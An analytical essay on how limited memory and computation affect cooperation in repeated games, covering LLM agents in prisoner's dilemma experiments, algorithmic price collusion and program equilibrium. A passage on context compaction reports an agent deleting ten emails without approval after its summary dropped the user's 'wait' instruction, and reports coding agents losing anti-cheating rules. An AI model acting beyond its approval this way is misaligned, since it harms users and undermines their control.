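This conversion is simple arithmetic, not a published finding, but it shows that lack of memory doesn't stop any present-day AI agent from counting rounds. For long games, Neyman's theorem requires at least one player's memory, in bits, to be tiny compared with the number of rounds. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so for the theorem to apply to a player with that much memory, the game would have to last far longer than 8,000 rounds. With business cards that fill a kilobyte, the first two stages of the code alone would take up to 16,000 rounds.

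A computer can't use its states as freely as an automaton can, because it also has to store its program, and most automata of this size have no short program. But a program that counts rounds is very short.

### Prompts as free counters

An agent built on a large language model doesn't even need those seven bits. The model usually keeps nothing between moves. Before each move, the software around it sends a text prompt, which usually contains the rules and the moves so far, and often the round number. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on managing such text in long tasks, calls this text the agent's "working state". An agent that reads "round 100 of 100" only has to compare two numbers, so it already has the round counter that Halpern and Pass wanted to show people.

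The time-dependent automaton, which Neyman mentions in connection with other games, fits this arrangement. Its action depends on the round number as well as on its state. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proof that rules out cooperation between players without limits also applies to these machines, because whoever might be the last to cooperate can make her machine defect in every state from that round on without adding any states.

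So if the players know T and can see the round number, no limit on states supports cooperation, because even a one-state machine can cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the hundredth.

But knowing the round number is of little use without knowing when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had language models play a 15-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt showed the current round but not the length of the game. The first version of the paper used constant defection, the solution for a game with a known end, as the benchmark for the models' play. The corrected version drops this comparison because players who don't know when the game ends can have good reason to cooperate.

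### Where language models run short

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and do a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that has to name its move at once can therefore carry out only a short calculation. It can do more computation if it first writes out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the difference with a task that resembles counting. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps. R1, the version that reasons first, managed more than 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

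Even meaningless tokens can help a model solve problems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy mathematics competition problems without any reasoning. It solved 45% of them, and 51% when filler such as a row of numbers came before the answer. The filler contained no information about the problem, so the improvement probably came from the extra computation.

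This limit may keep a model from solving an unfamiliar game in one go, but it hardly explains cooperation in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, where the agent only needs to compare two payoffs. One short argument covers the full induction for games of any length, so a hundred rounds don't require a hundred steps. A model may also have learned the argument's conclusion in training.

Users can also cap the number of tokens that a model may generate. Pechon-Elkins and Chun set a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, and when a model returned nothing within it, the software silently filled in a fixed move. This affected all the games in the study and made the results for one model, Kimi K2, unusable. In a word-matching game, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from such errors. Neyman's cap on states still lets a player choose the best machine within the cap, whereas an agent that runs out of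 tokens makes no choice, and a researcher may mistake the programmer's default move for cooperation or defection.

### When the history no longer fits

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens. If each round of a game takes ten tokens, a million-token window can hold 100,000 rounds. The window therefore matters mainly when the game is a small part of much longer work, as when two agents share a computing budget during a software project.

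In long tasks, agent software regularly replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. It often does so before the context window is full, because models become less accurate as the text gets longer, even if all the relevant information is still in it. *Slipstream* cites accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85%.

Summaries often leave out instructions. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating at the start of a long task. The agents had been asked to keep any lasting constraints in their summaries, but on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so an omitted rule rarely returns. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

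In real coding sessions, the first summary after users gave instructions dropped 19% of those instructions. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who told an agent not to act until she said so. The agent obeyed until a summary dropped the instruction, and then it deleted ten emails without approval.

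None of these agents was playing a repeated game, but the same losses could affect an agent that was. If a summary omits the number of rounds, the agent has no known end to reason back from. If it omits an earlier defection, or the agent's plan to punish defections, the agent can no longer carry out its threat. A summary may also keep the round number, which takes only a few characters, and an agent that can write files can store the number there. Neyman's cap, by contrast, removes the machines that can count to the end and leaves grim available.

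The players in his theorem also know each other's limits. An agent's memory after compaction is harder to predict. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), a model compressing 96,000 tokens produces short and inconsistent summaries.

### Keeping count without help

If the prompt contains neither the round number nor the full history, the agent has to keep its own count. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested a similar skill with long lists of changes to a few variables. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well when each change set a variable to a stated value. When a change added something to a variable's current value, or swapped two variables, the models' accuracy fell to chance once the text reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

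By the paper's definitions, the best-known cooperative strategies need only the easier kinds of tracking. A grim player has to remember whether the opponent has ever defected, and once the answer is yes, it stays yes. A tit-for-tat player has to remember only the opponent's last move, which the next round overwrites. Counting requires adding to a current value, and the models failed at this. But the additions in the test start again from zero after reaching a maximum, which makes them formally harder than a single count from 1 to 100. The test therefore doesn't prove that these models would lose count of the rounds.

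Even a small chance of error at each step makes a long count unreliable. Sinha and colleagues show that if a model gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the result, it has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. In their experiments, models also became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before answering avoided it.

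*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that two open models from OpenAI keep a count by recomputing it from their internal representations of the last eight to twelve items. An automaton would instead store the count in a single state and update that state with each new item. When the models got the count wrong, they could still read the items correctly but had failed to update the count.

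A cap on an agent's states protects cooperation in a way that an unreliable count doesn't. Suppose Row plays a 100-round game against grim and plans to defect in the last round. Her count is right 60% of the time, one round ahead 20% of the time and one round behind 20% of the time. She gains a point if her count is right, loses one if it is ahead and she defects in round 99, and gains nothing if it is behind and the game ends before she defects. On average she gains 0.4 points, so she should still try. A cap below 100 states would make this plan impossible.

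### Pricing algorithms that see only the last period

Some learning agents have as little memory as the theorems assume. Economists have studied pricing algorithms that use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each price is in each situation and updates it with experience. In many of these studies, the situation consists only of last period's prices. If two firms can each choose among 15 prices, there are 225 situations, so the learned strategy needs at most 225 states. Once prices settle, the algorithm's input is the same every period, so it can't time a price cut for the last one.

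Such algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) credits Calvano and colleagues with showing in 2020 that the algorithms can sustain collusion with strategies similar to the grim strategy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves, for any number of firms, under what conditions high prices persist, and gives a lower bound on the probability that they emerge.

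The punishment can be milder than grim trigger. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), the algorithm learned to punish a deviation for only one period. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, that would be enough, because a player who defects gains one point and then loses two.

*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* found that pricing algorithms without memory can also collude for some time, although the collusion eventually fails. In a model from *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024), algorithms with one period of memory colluded much less than algorithms with none. An algorithm without memory can't punish a rival for an earlier price cut, so its high prices must come from the way it learns.

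These studies don't test Neyman's theorem, because the algorithms don't face a known end. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), a run stops when the algorithms' preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 periods, or after a billion periods at the latest. The algorithms see only last period's prices, so they couldn't respond to an end even if the programmer had fixed one. Their collusion is closer to the equilibria that the folk theorem describes for endless games.

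The firm that uses the algorithm isn't limited in this way. If it knew that the market would close after 1,000 periods, it could add the period number to the table, which would then have 225,000 situations. Learning would take longer, but a computer could easily store the table. Or the firm could switch off the algorithm before the last period and cut the price itself.

### Unable, unprompted or unwilling

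A language-model agent may cooperate to the end of a game of known length because it can't work out the backward induction, because it could but nothing in the prompt leads it to, or because it understands the argument and still prefers to cooperate.

These explanations are hard to tell apart from the moves alone. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 play a four-player dilemma called a public goods game. Each player had 20 units per round, and every unit put into a common pot returned 0.4 units to each player. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but with one exception it didn't contribute less in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo concludes that the models respond to the general type of game and don't reason backwards from the end.

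But a player in the last round doesn't need to reason backwards. She loses 0.6 units for each unit she contributes, whatever the others do, so the model may have failed to make this simple comparison or may have had a preference for contributing. Training to follow instructions may also encourage cooperation, since the versions with this training contributed more at the start than those without it. The results also may not apply to more capable models, some of which defect in the last round, as Teo notes.

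Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing the prompt. They could first ask the agent how two players who care only about their own points would play. An agent that cannot do the induction will get this wrong. If the agent answers correctly, they could ask it to think through the last round before it moves. An agent that had not thought about the end may now defect, while one that prefers to cooperate will explain the argument for defecting and cooperate anyway.

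Neyman's theorem doesn't describe any of these agents. His players can work out which strategy is best but may be unable to carry it out. Row knows that defecting in round 100 would raise her payoff, but none of the machines she is allowed to use can do it. A language model that can't work out the induction could easily defect in round 100 if it thought of doing so. The results on how hard it is to find a best reply fit its situation better.

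An agent that doesn't think about the end of the game overlooks a better strategy that it could use, so its cooperation isn't an equilibrium. A different prompt may be enough to stop the agent from cooperating. Neyman's players would keep cooperating however long they thought about the game.

The points in the table aren't the real payoffs of an agent that prefers to cooperate. Suppose the agent values each of the other player's points w times as much as one of its own. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 + 3w from cooperating and 4 from defecting. Against a defector, it gets 4w from cooperating and 1 + w from defecting. If w is more than one third, cooperating is better in both cases, so the agent cooperates in every round, including the last, however much memory it has.

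A developer could build an agent to which the theory of limited memory applies. The agent would have to pursue only its own points and choose its strategy well, but see only the last ten rounds, unnumbered, and have no files for notes. Two such agents could cooperate throughout a 100-round game by playing grim, as other players with bounded recall can.

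## What do language-model agents do when they know the last round?

Language models differ in how they respond to a known last round. In ten-round games, some cooperate to the end, some cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, and some defect from the start. Only the second group clearly responds to the last round, and they seem to reason back from it by only one step.

### Ten rounds with the end in view

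In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, and four of these are prisoner's dilemmas. In the standard one, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Before each move, the model read the rules, the total number of rounds, the number of the current round and the full history. It therefore didn't need to remember or count anything. The two moves had neutral labels such as J and F, so a model couldn't simply react to the word "cooperate". These are the shares of games in which some of the models cooperated:

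| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 62.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 62.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 64.4% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 65.5% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 32.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 50.0% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
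| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about equally often in round 9. In round 10, Opus 4.6 cooperated at about the same rate as before, while Gemini 3 Pro defected in every game. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in at most 2.7% of games in any round.

The 57% figure for Opus 4.6 mostly reflects how many of its opponents were still cooperating, not indecision. Apart from GPT-5 Nano, the models in the table played only against scripts, which included tit-for-tat, grim, constant defection and random play. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. The change between rounds 9 and 10 is more informative, and for Opus 4.6 it was one extra cooperative move in 72 games. Affonso also reports that, in the standard dilemma, the larger Claude models cooperated 100% of the time with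 a script that always cooperates, so they didn't defect against it even in the last round.

These numbers are imprecise because each of the larger models met each script only once per game. With 72 games, the margin of error around 57% runs from about 45% to 68%. Some of the 72 games also aren't prisoner's dilemmas. In one, two players draw on a shared resource that collapses if they take too much, so restraint can be in a player's own interest even in the last round. Backward induction therefore doesn't predict zero cooperation for the whole set, as Affonso suggests. But with thirteen scripts and four dilemmas, about 52 of the 72 games should be prisoner's dilemmas, and for those it does predict zero cooperation.

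### One step back from the end

Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's play to the equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues, in which a rational player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it near the end. The written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models fits this comparison. It often referred to trust and reputation until round 9, and then shifted to words such as "strategic" and "defect".

A simpler explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro expected its opponent to reciprocate to the end, which doesn't require it to have been hiding anything about itself. Defecting only in the last round is the best reply to such an opponent. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates in round 9 and defects in round 10 earns 3 + 5 = 8 points in those rounds, while one who defects in both earns 5 + 1 = 6.

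If Gemini 3 Pro had expected the other player to defect in round 10 as well, cooperating in round 9 would have earned it only 3 + 1 = 4 points over the two rounds, compared with 5 + 1 = 6 for defecting in both. Defecting in round 9 for this reason is the second step of backward induction. The data show no sign of this step, since Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in the same share of games in rounds 8 and 9. Two copies of a model that always cooperates for nine rounds and then defects would earn 28 points each, and either could earn 30 by defecting one round earlier.

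Affonso's nine largest models never played each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether cooperation between two of them would start to unravel. People learn over many games to stop cooperating earlier. The models couldn't learn this way because the prompt contained only the history of the current game.

### Which machines do the models resemble?

Affonso summarises each model by how often it cooperates after the opponent has cooperated and how often it cooperates after the opponent has defected. This describes the model as a small machine that remembers only the opponent's last move and sometimes makes random choices.

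| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 Nano is close to the one-state machine that always defects, and Opus 4.6 is close to tit-for-tat. LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, cooperated slightly more often after its opponent defected, which doesn't match any standard strategy.

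Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and likens them to grim because they almost never cooperate after a defection, but tit-for-tat never does so either. The two strategies differ when the opponent has returned to cooperation after defecting, and neither number isolates that case. Gemini 3 Pro's lower figure in the first column isn't clear evidence of a grudge, since one in nine of the moves it covers was made in the last round, when the model always defects.

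Over the whole game, Gemini 3 Pro's play resembles a time-dependent automaton, which reciprocates until the prompt announces the last round and then defects.

### Changes from one generation to the next

A developer's newer model may cooperate much more or much less than the one it replaces. Over all rounds of the cooperation games, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). The rate for its smaller Nano models fell from 15.1% (GPT-4.1 Nano) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano). The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and then 56.8% (Gemini 3).

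GPT-5 Mini defects in 94% of rounds and GPT-4o Mini in 50%, so a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects a little less than twice as often. Affonso mistakenly warns that it would defect 33 times as often. The factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model.

The trends are also less regular among larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7% of rounds, GPT-5.3 in 23.0% and GPT-5.4 in 48.4%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56.2% and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 35.7%.

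Some comparisons between models are also confounded by differences in their opponents. The larger Claude models cooperated in about 70% of rounds and the two small Haiku versions in about 40%. But the larger models played only against scripts, while the Haiku models also played against other language models, many of which defected. Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated 72% of the time, and the standard Haiku 4.5's opponents only 50%. A gap remains in moves that follow an opponent's cooperation, where Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and Haiku 69%.

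An earlier experiment supports at least one of these comparisons. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which language models competed with classic strategies and successful players multiplied. They found that OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they did much worse as a result, while Google's exploited cooperative opponents. Affonso's data include their newer pair of models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o Mini again cooperated more. In the next generation of small models, Google's cooperated more than OpenAI's.

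### Does it matter whether the end is fixed or random?

A model that reasons about the end of a game should play differently when it knows the last round than when the game may always continue. Zheng, Zhou and Wang tested this in June 2025. Their paper, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, shares its main title with the 2008 paper on costly computation but is unrelated to it. In some games, the prompt gave a fixed length of one, two or four rounds. In others, it gave the probability that the game would continue after each round (0, 0.5 or 0.75), so the expected lengths were also one, two and four rounds.

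On average, the six models cooperated more when the end was random than when they knew the last round. In the longest games, they cooperated 38% of the time with a random end and 24% with a known one. The difference was similar for people in the 2005 experiment that Zheng and colleagues copied, who cooperated 38% and 21% of the time. The results for individual models were quite different from the average.

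| Model | One round | Continues with probability 0 | Four rounds | Random end, four rounds on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% | 30.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 25.0% | 62.5% | 40.6% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 21.1% | 13.5% |
| o1, reasoning | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

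The two Claude models account for the whole increase. On average, the other four cooperated slightly less when the end was random than when it was fixed.

The first two columns describe the same game, because a zero probability of continuing means there will be exactly one round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of games when told there would be one round, but in all of them when told the probability of continuing was zero. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning the possibility of more rounds was enough to trigger cooperation, even when the prompt ruled them out. People cooperated about 10% of the time under either description.

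The models also did not respond to the probability that the game would continue. With the payoffs in this experiment, two grim players can sustain cooperation only if that probability is at least 0.54. When it increased from 0.5 to 0.75, human cooperation rose from 27% to 38%, but the models' average stayed at 38%. The percentages for one-round games are all multiples of 1/32, so each probably comes from only 32 choices, but a jump from 37.5% to 100% is too large to be chance.

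Teo found a similar pattern in June 2026 with Qwen 2.5, in the four-player public goods game described earlier. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more of its 20 units per round when there was always an 80% chance of another round than when the game lasted ten rounds. The direction agrees with theory, because players who threaten to stop contributing can sustain full contributions if that chance is at least 50%. The smaller versions contributed about the same in both cases.

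In the last round of Teo's main experiment, the largest model still contributed an average of 8 units, which reduced its payoff by 4.8 units. People in the same game contributed about 3 units. Telling the model that it was in the last round rarely made a difference.

When Teo told the model what the other players would contribute, it raised its own contribution by 0.5 to 0.7 units for each extra unit of theirs, which is within the usual range for people. So the model didn't behave this way because it ignored the other players.

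The last-round test has a weakness, however. In the example prompt that Teo prints, the history stops after round 2 of 10, and the next line is an announcement of the final round. If the models received prompts like this, they had conflicting information about where they were in the game. The prompts also called for only a number, which did little to elicit reasoning before the answer.

Affonso's results only partly support Teo's suggestion that more capable models may reason backwards. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 fit the suggestion, but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't.

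### When the players don't know the length

Late cooperation is evidence about backward induction only if the players know when the game must end. In the first version of their study, from March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun overlooked this when they compared the models' play with constant defection. They wrote that the game had a random length with a known upper limit of 15 rounds, which would have been enough to start the unraveling, but the prompts gave neither the length nor a limit.

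The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in Affonso's standard dilemma. With these payoffs, a player facing grim does at least as well by cooperating whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. A model that has no reason to expect the game to stop can therefore cooperate in round 15 out of self-interest alone.

In the original records, cooperation fell to 76% as the game went on, but this apparent unraveling came mostly from defections that the software filled in when Kimi K2 gave empty answers. These made up 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 recorded moves. Among valid answers, cooperation was 94.5% in the first two rounds and still 89.5% in rounds 11 to 15.

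Six of the seven models in this study also took part in Affonso's experiment, where their cooperation rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5 Mini to 50% for GPT-4o Mini. In the games with a hidden length, the models together cooperated about 90% of the time, so GPT-5 Mini must have cooperated in at least about a third of its moves.

The hidden end may be one reason for the difference, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun also let players send each other messages and make promises, and their models faced no scripts that always defect. The comparison shows that a model's cooperation rate in one experiment can't be treated as a fixed trait. To isolate the effect of a known end, an experiment would need to keep the models, opponents and messages the same and change only the sentence about the game's length.

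Payne and Alloui-Cros instead told their models the chance that the game would stop after each round (10%, 25% or 75%), and the models often mentioned it in their reasons. In one game, Gemini gave the 25% chance as a reason to defect and take points now, although its opponent had already defected twice. The software also stopped any game that reached 30 rounds, as about one in 21 would with a 10% stopping chance. The prompt, as they describe it, didn't mention this limit, so the limit couldn't start the unraveling.

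### Does more reasoning bring more unraveling?

If models cooperate in late rounds mainly because they fail to think ahead, those that reason at length before answering should defect sooner. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated in games of fixed length. They also defected almost always when the end was random and the chance of another round was 75%, where mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. The known end therefore can't be what made them defect, although their play in the fixed-length games looks like backward induction carried to the first round. They may have defected in every game because defection gives a higher payoff in any single round. The third reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cooperated in 41% of moves in the four-round games.

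Affonso's data include three pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they reason at length first. These are their cooperation rates over whole games:

| Pair | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

In all three pairs, the version with extended reasoning scored higher than the standard version in games that test strategic depth, but it wasn't much less cooperative. The standard versions also wrote out some reasoning before each move, so the two kinds of model differ less than their labels suggest.

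DeepSeek-R1's cooperation rate was below 2% in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, lower than DeepSeek-V3's, but 37% in Affonso's, higher than DeepSeek-V3's. The experiments used different payoffs, opponents, prompts and numbers of rounds, and perhaps different versions of the model, so it isn't clear what caused the difference.

Teo cites two 2025 studies of public goods games, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models contributed less than other models. In Teo's own experiment, larger models also settled at slightly lower contributions. Both findings are about how much the models contributed over a game, and don't show that contributions collapsed because the models knew which round was last.

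More reasoning doesn't have to lead to defection from the start, even for a player who cares only about points. In Affonso's standard dilemma, always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 5 + 9 = 14 points over ten rounds, while cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 27 + 5 = 32. A model that reasons carefully about its likely opponent may therefore cooperate longer than one that considers only that defection is dominant. Full backward induction also assumes that the opponent has reasoned in the same way, and the models have little reason to be sure of that.

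A direct test would run one model under several limits on the length of its reasoning, tell it the number of rounds, and record when it first defects. None of these experiments did this. If longer reasoning causes unraveling, the first defection should move from round 10 to round 9 and then to earlier rounds as the limit rises. If reasoning only helps the model notice the last round, the first defection should come no earlier than round 10, even at the highest limit.

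### Which explanation fits the data?

Inability probably doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 cooperated in round 10, since the prompt identified the last round. Affonso also found that the models' scores differed much less in games of strategic depth than in cooperation. But those games test a different choice, and Affonso accepts that the experiment can't rule out that the Claude models weren't inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation.

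Affonso favours the explanation that these models value cooperation for its own sake. Their written reasons often mention fairness and mutual benefit, even in the final round. Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 0.2 times for GPT-5 Nano. But a model that values cooperation unconditionally should also cooperate with defectors, and Opus 4.6 rarely did. Its play fits better with a preference for treating others as they have treated it.

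The prompt may also matter. As Affonso describes it, the prompt states the payoffs but never tells the model to earn as many points as it can. Without that instruction, a model that gives up two points to return a favour isn't making an error. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their scores, but they didn't test a known last round. Adding the instruction to Affonso's ten-round games would show how much the Claude models' final-round cooperation depends on its absence.

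Reputation can't explain cooperation in the last round, because there is no later round in which it would help. It can explain why Gemini 3 Pro cooperated before then, but so can a simple expectation that the opponent will reciprocate. Telling the model that it is playing an exact copy of itself would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that reasons about its opponent should then expect the copy to defect in round 10 and start defecting earlier, while a model that defects in the last round out of habit should play as before.

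Memorised game theory probably explains some of the agents' behaviour. The prisoner's dilemma is widely discussed, and its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are recognisable even under neutral labels. GPT-5 Nano used the words "optimal" and "equilibrium" about three times as often as Opus 4.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's different responses to two descriptions of a one-round game are stronger evidence than these word counts, because a model that worked from the payoffs would have responded to both in the same way. Teo's results with Qwen 2.5 also support this explanation.

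All these models were presumably trained on similar accounts of the prisoner's dilemma, so memorised theory can't by itself explain why they differ. Training after the first stage of learning from text is a more likely cause, because developers use it to shape how a model treats other people. Affonso points to differences between developers, but the developer is only a rough guide to how much a model cooperates, since cooperation rates ranged from 8% to 57% among Google's models and from 2% to 54% among OpenAI's. Successive versions from one developer can also differ only at the end of the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about equally often in round 9, but in round 10 Sonnet 4.5's rate fell to 32% while Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 59%.

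## Can limited computation also undermine cooperation between AI agents?

A limit on memory can protect cooperation by stopping players from counting to the last round. But a limit on computation can destroy cooperation that depends on agents reading each other's code, because an agent that can't work out what its opponent will do has no good reason to trust it.

### Programs that read each other's code

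Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes a simple cooperative example, a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program earn 3 points each, even in a one-round game. If Row's code differs at all, Column's program defects and Row earns at most 1 point.

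Defecting is still the better move whatever Column does. But Row now chooses a program, and Column's move depends on that program.

A known last round doesn't prevent cooperation here. In a game of 100 rounds, a program could always cooperate with an exact copy of itself and always defect against any other program. A program that plans to defect in round 100 isn't an exact copy, so it faces defection from round 1 and earns at most 100 points instead of 300. Cooperation therefore doesn't require limits on the players' memory. Constant defection is still an equilibrium too, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves for the one-round game.

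Cooperation that requires exact copies is fragile, however. If somebody adds a comment to one of the two programs, they no longer match and both defect. They also defect if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and others, replaced the test for identical code with a search for a mathematical proof. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements. But the 2014 version could search through proofs of any length, so no computer could run it. Critch limited the search to proofs of at most k characters.

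Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their search limit, k, is large enough. This isn't obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that both will search until they reach the limit and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none of them answered correctly at first.

FairBot cooperates with itself because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove the statement "if p has a proof, then p is true", it can also prove p. Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If p had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make p true. The system can prove this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove p.

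The original theorem doesn't limit the length of that proof, so a program with a budget might give up too early. Critch's version keeps track of the length:

1. Write a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a short proof, the two programs cooperate." Here "short" means well below k characters.
2. Suppose that S has a short proof. The system can check that proof line by line, and so can also prove that S has a short proof.
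3. S promises cooperation if it has a short proof, so these two proofs together prove that the programs cooperate. If the combined proof fits into k characters, both programs find it and do cooperate.
4. A short proof of S would therefore lead to cooperation. This is exactly what S states, so the argument so far is a proof of S.
5. If this proof of S is itself short, the programs cooperate.

The budget matters in steps 3 and 5, where the proofs have to fit within it. Most of the proof in step 4 has a fixed length. Only the number k grows with the budget, and it takes about 20 binary digits for a budget of a million characters and 40 for a trillion. The available space grows much faster than the proof, so the proof fits once the budget is above some threshold. With a very small budget, both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch proves that there is a threshold but doesn't calculate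 it.

Critch proves that any two programs, even dissimilar ones, will cooperate if each has a large enough budget and cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each program must also get extra space for longer opponents, and this space must grow somewhat faster than the length of the opponent's code.

The same logic can also lead programs to defect. Duclaux and colleagues examine a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program, which seems more trusting, defect once their budgets are large enough, because a proof that both will defect would make both defect. If their budgets were too small to find that proof, both would cooperate. Whether a small budget helps or hurts cooperation therefore depends on what a program does when it finds no proof.

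A budget can also make FairBot defect against a program that cooperates with it. Suppose Column's program looks for a proof that its opponent is one particular program, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Row submits FairBot, which isn't that program, so Column's program cooperates. But to verify this, FairBot must prove, in at most k characters, that a search through all proofs of up to k characters will find nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that such proofs don't always fit within the limit. Showing that this one fits would settle an open problem about the length of proofs.

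### Copying a simulated opponent

A program could run its opponent's program and copy its move instead of looking for a proof. But if both players do this, Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on without end. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating the opponent and copying its move.

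When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. With the payoffs used here, cooperation is the best reply to such a program as long as ε is below two thirds.

A larger ε shortens the chain but gives more away to defectors:

| Chance of cooperating outright (ε) | Average number of runs | Chance of needing more than 20 runs | Average payoff of a constant defector |
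|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 82% | 1.03 |
| 5% | 20 | 36% | 1.15 |
| 20% | 5 | 1% | 1.60 |

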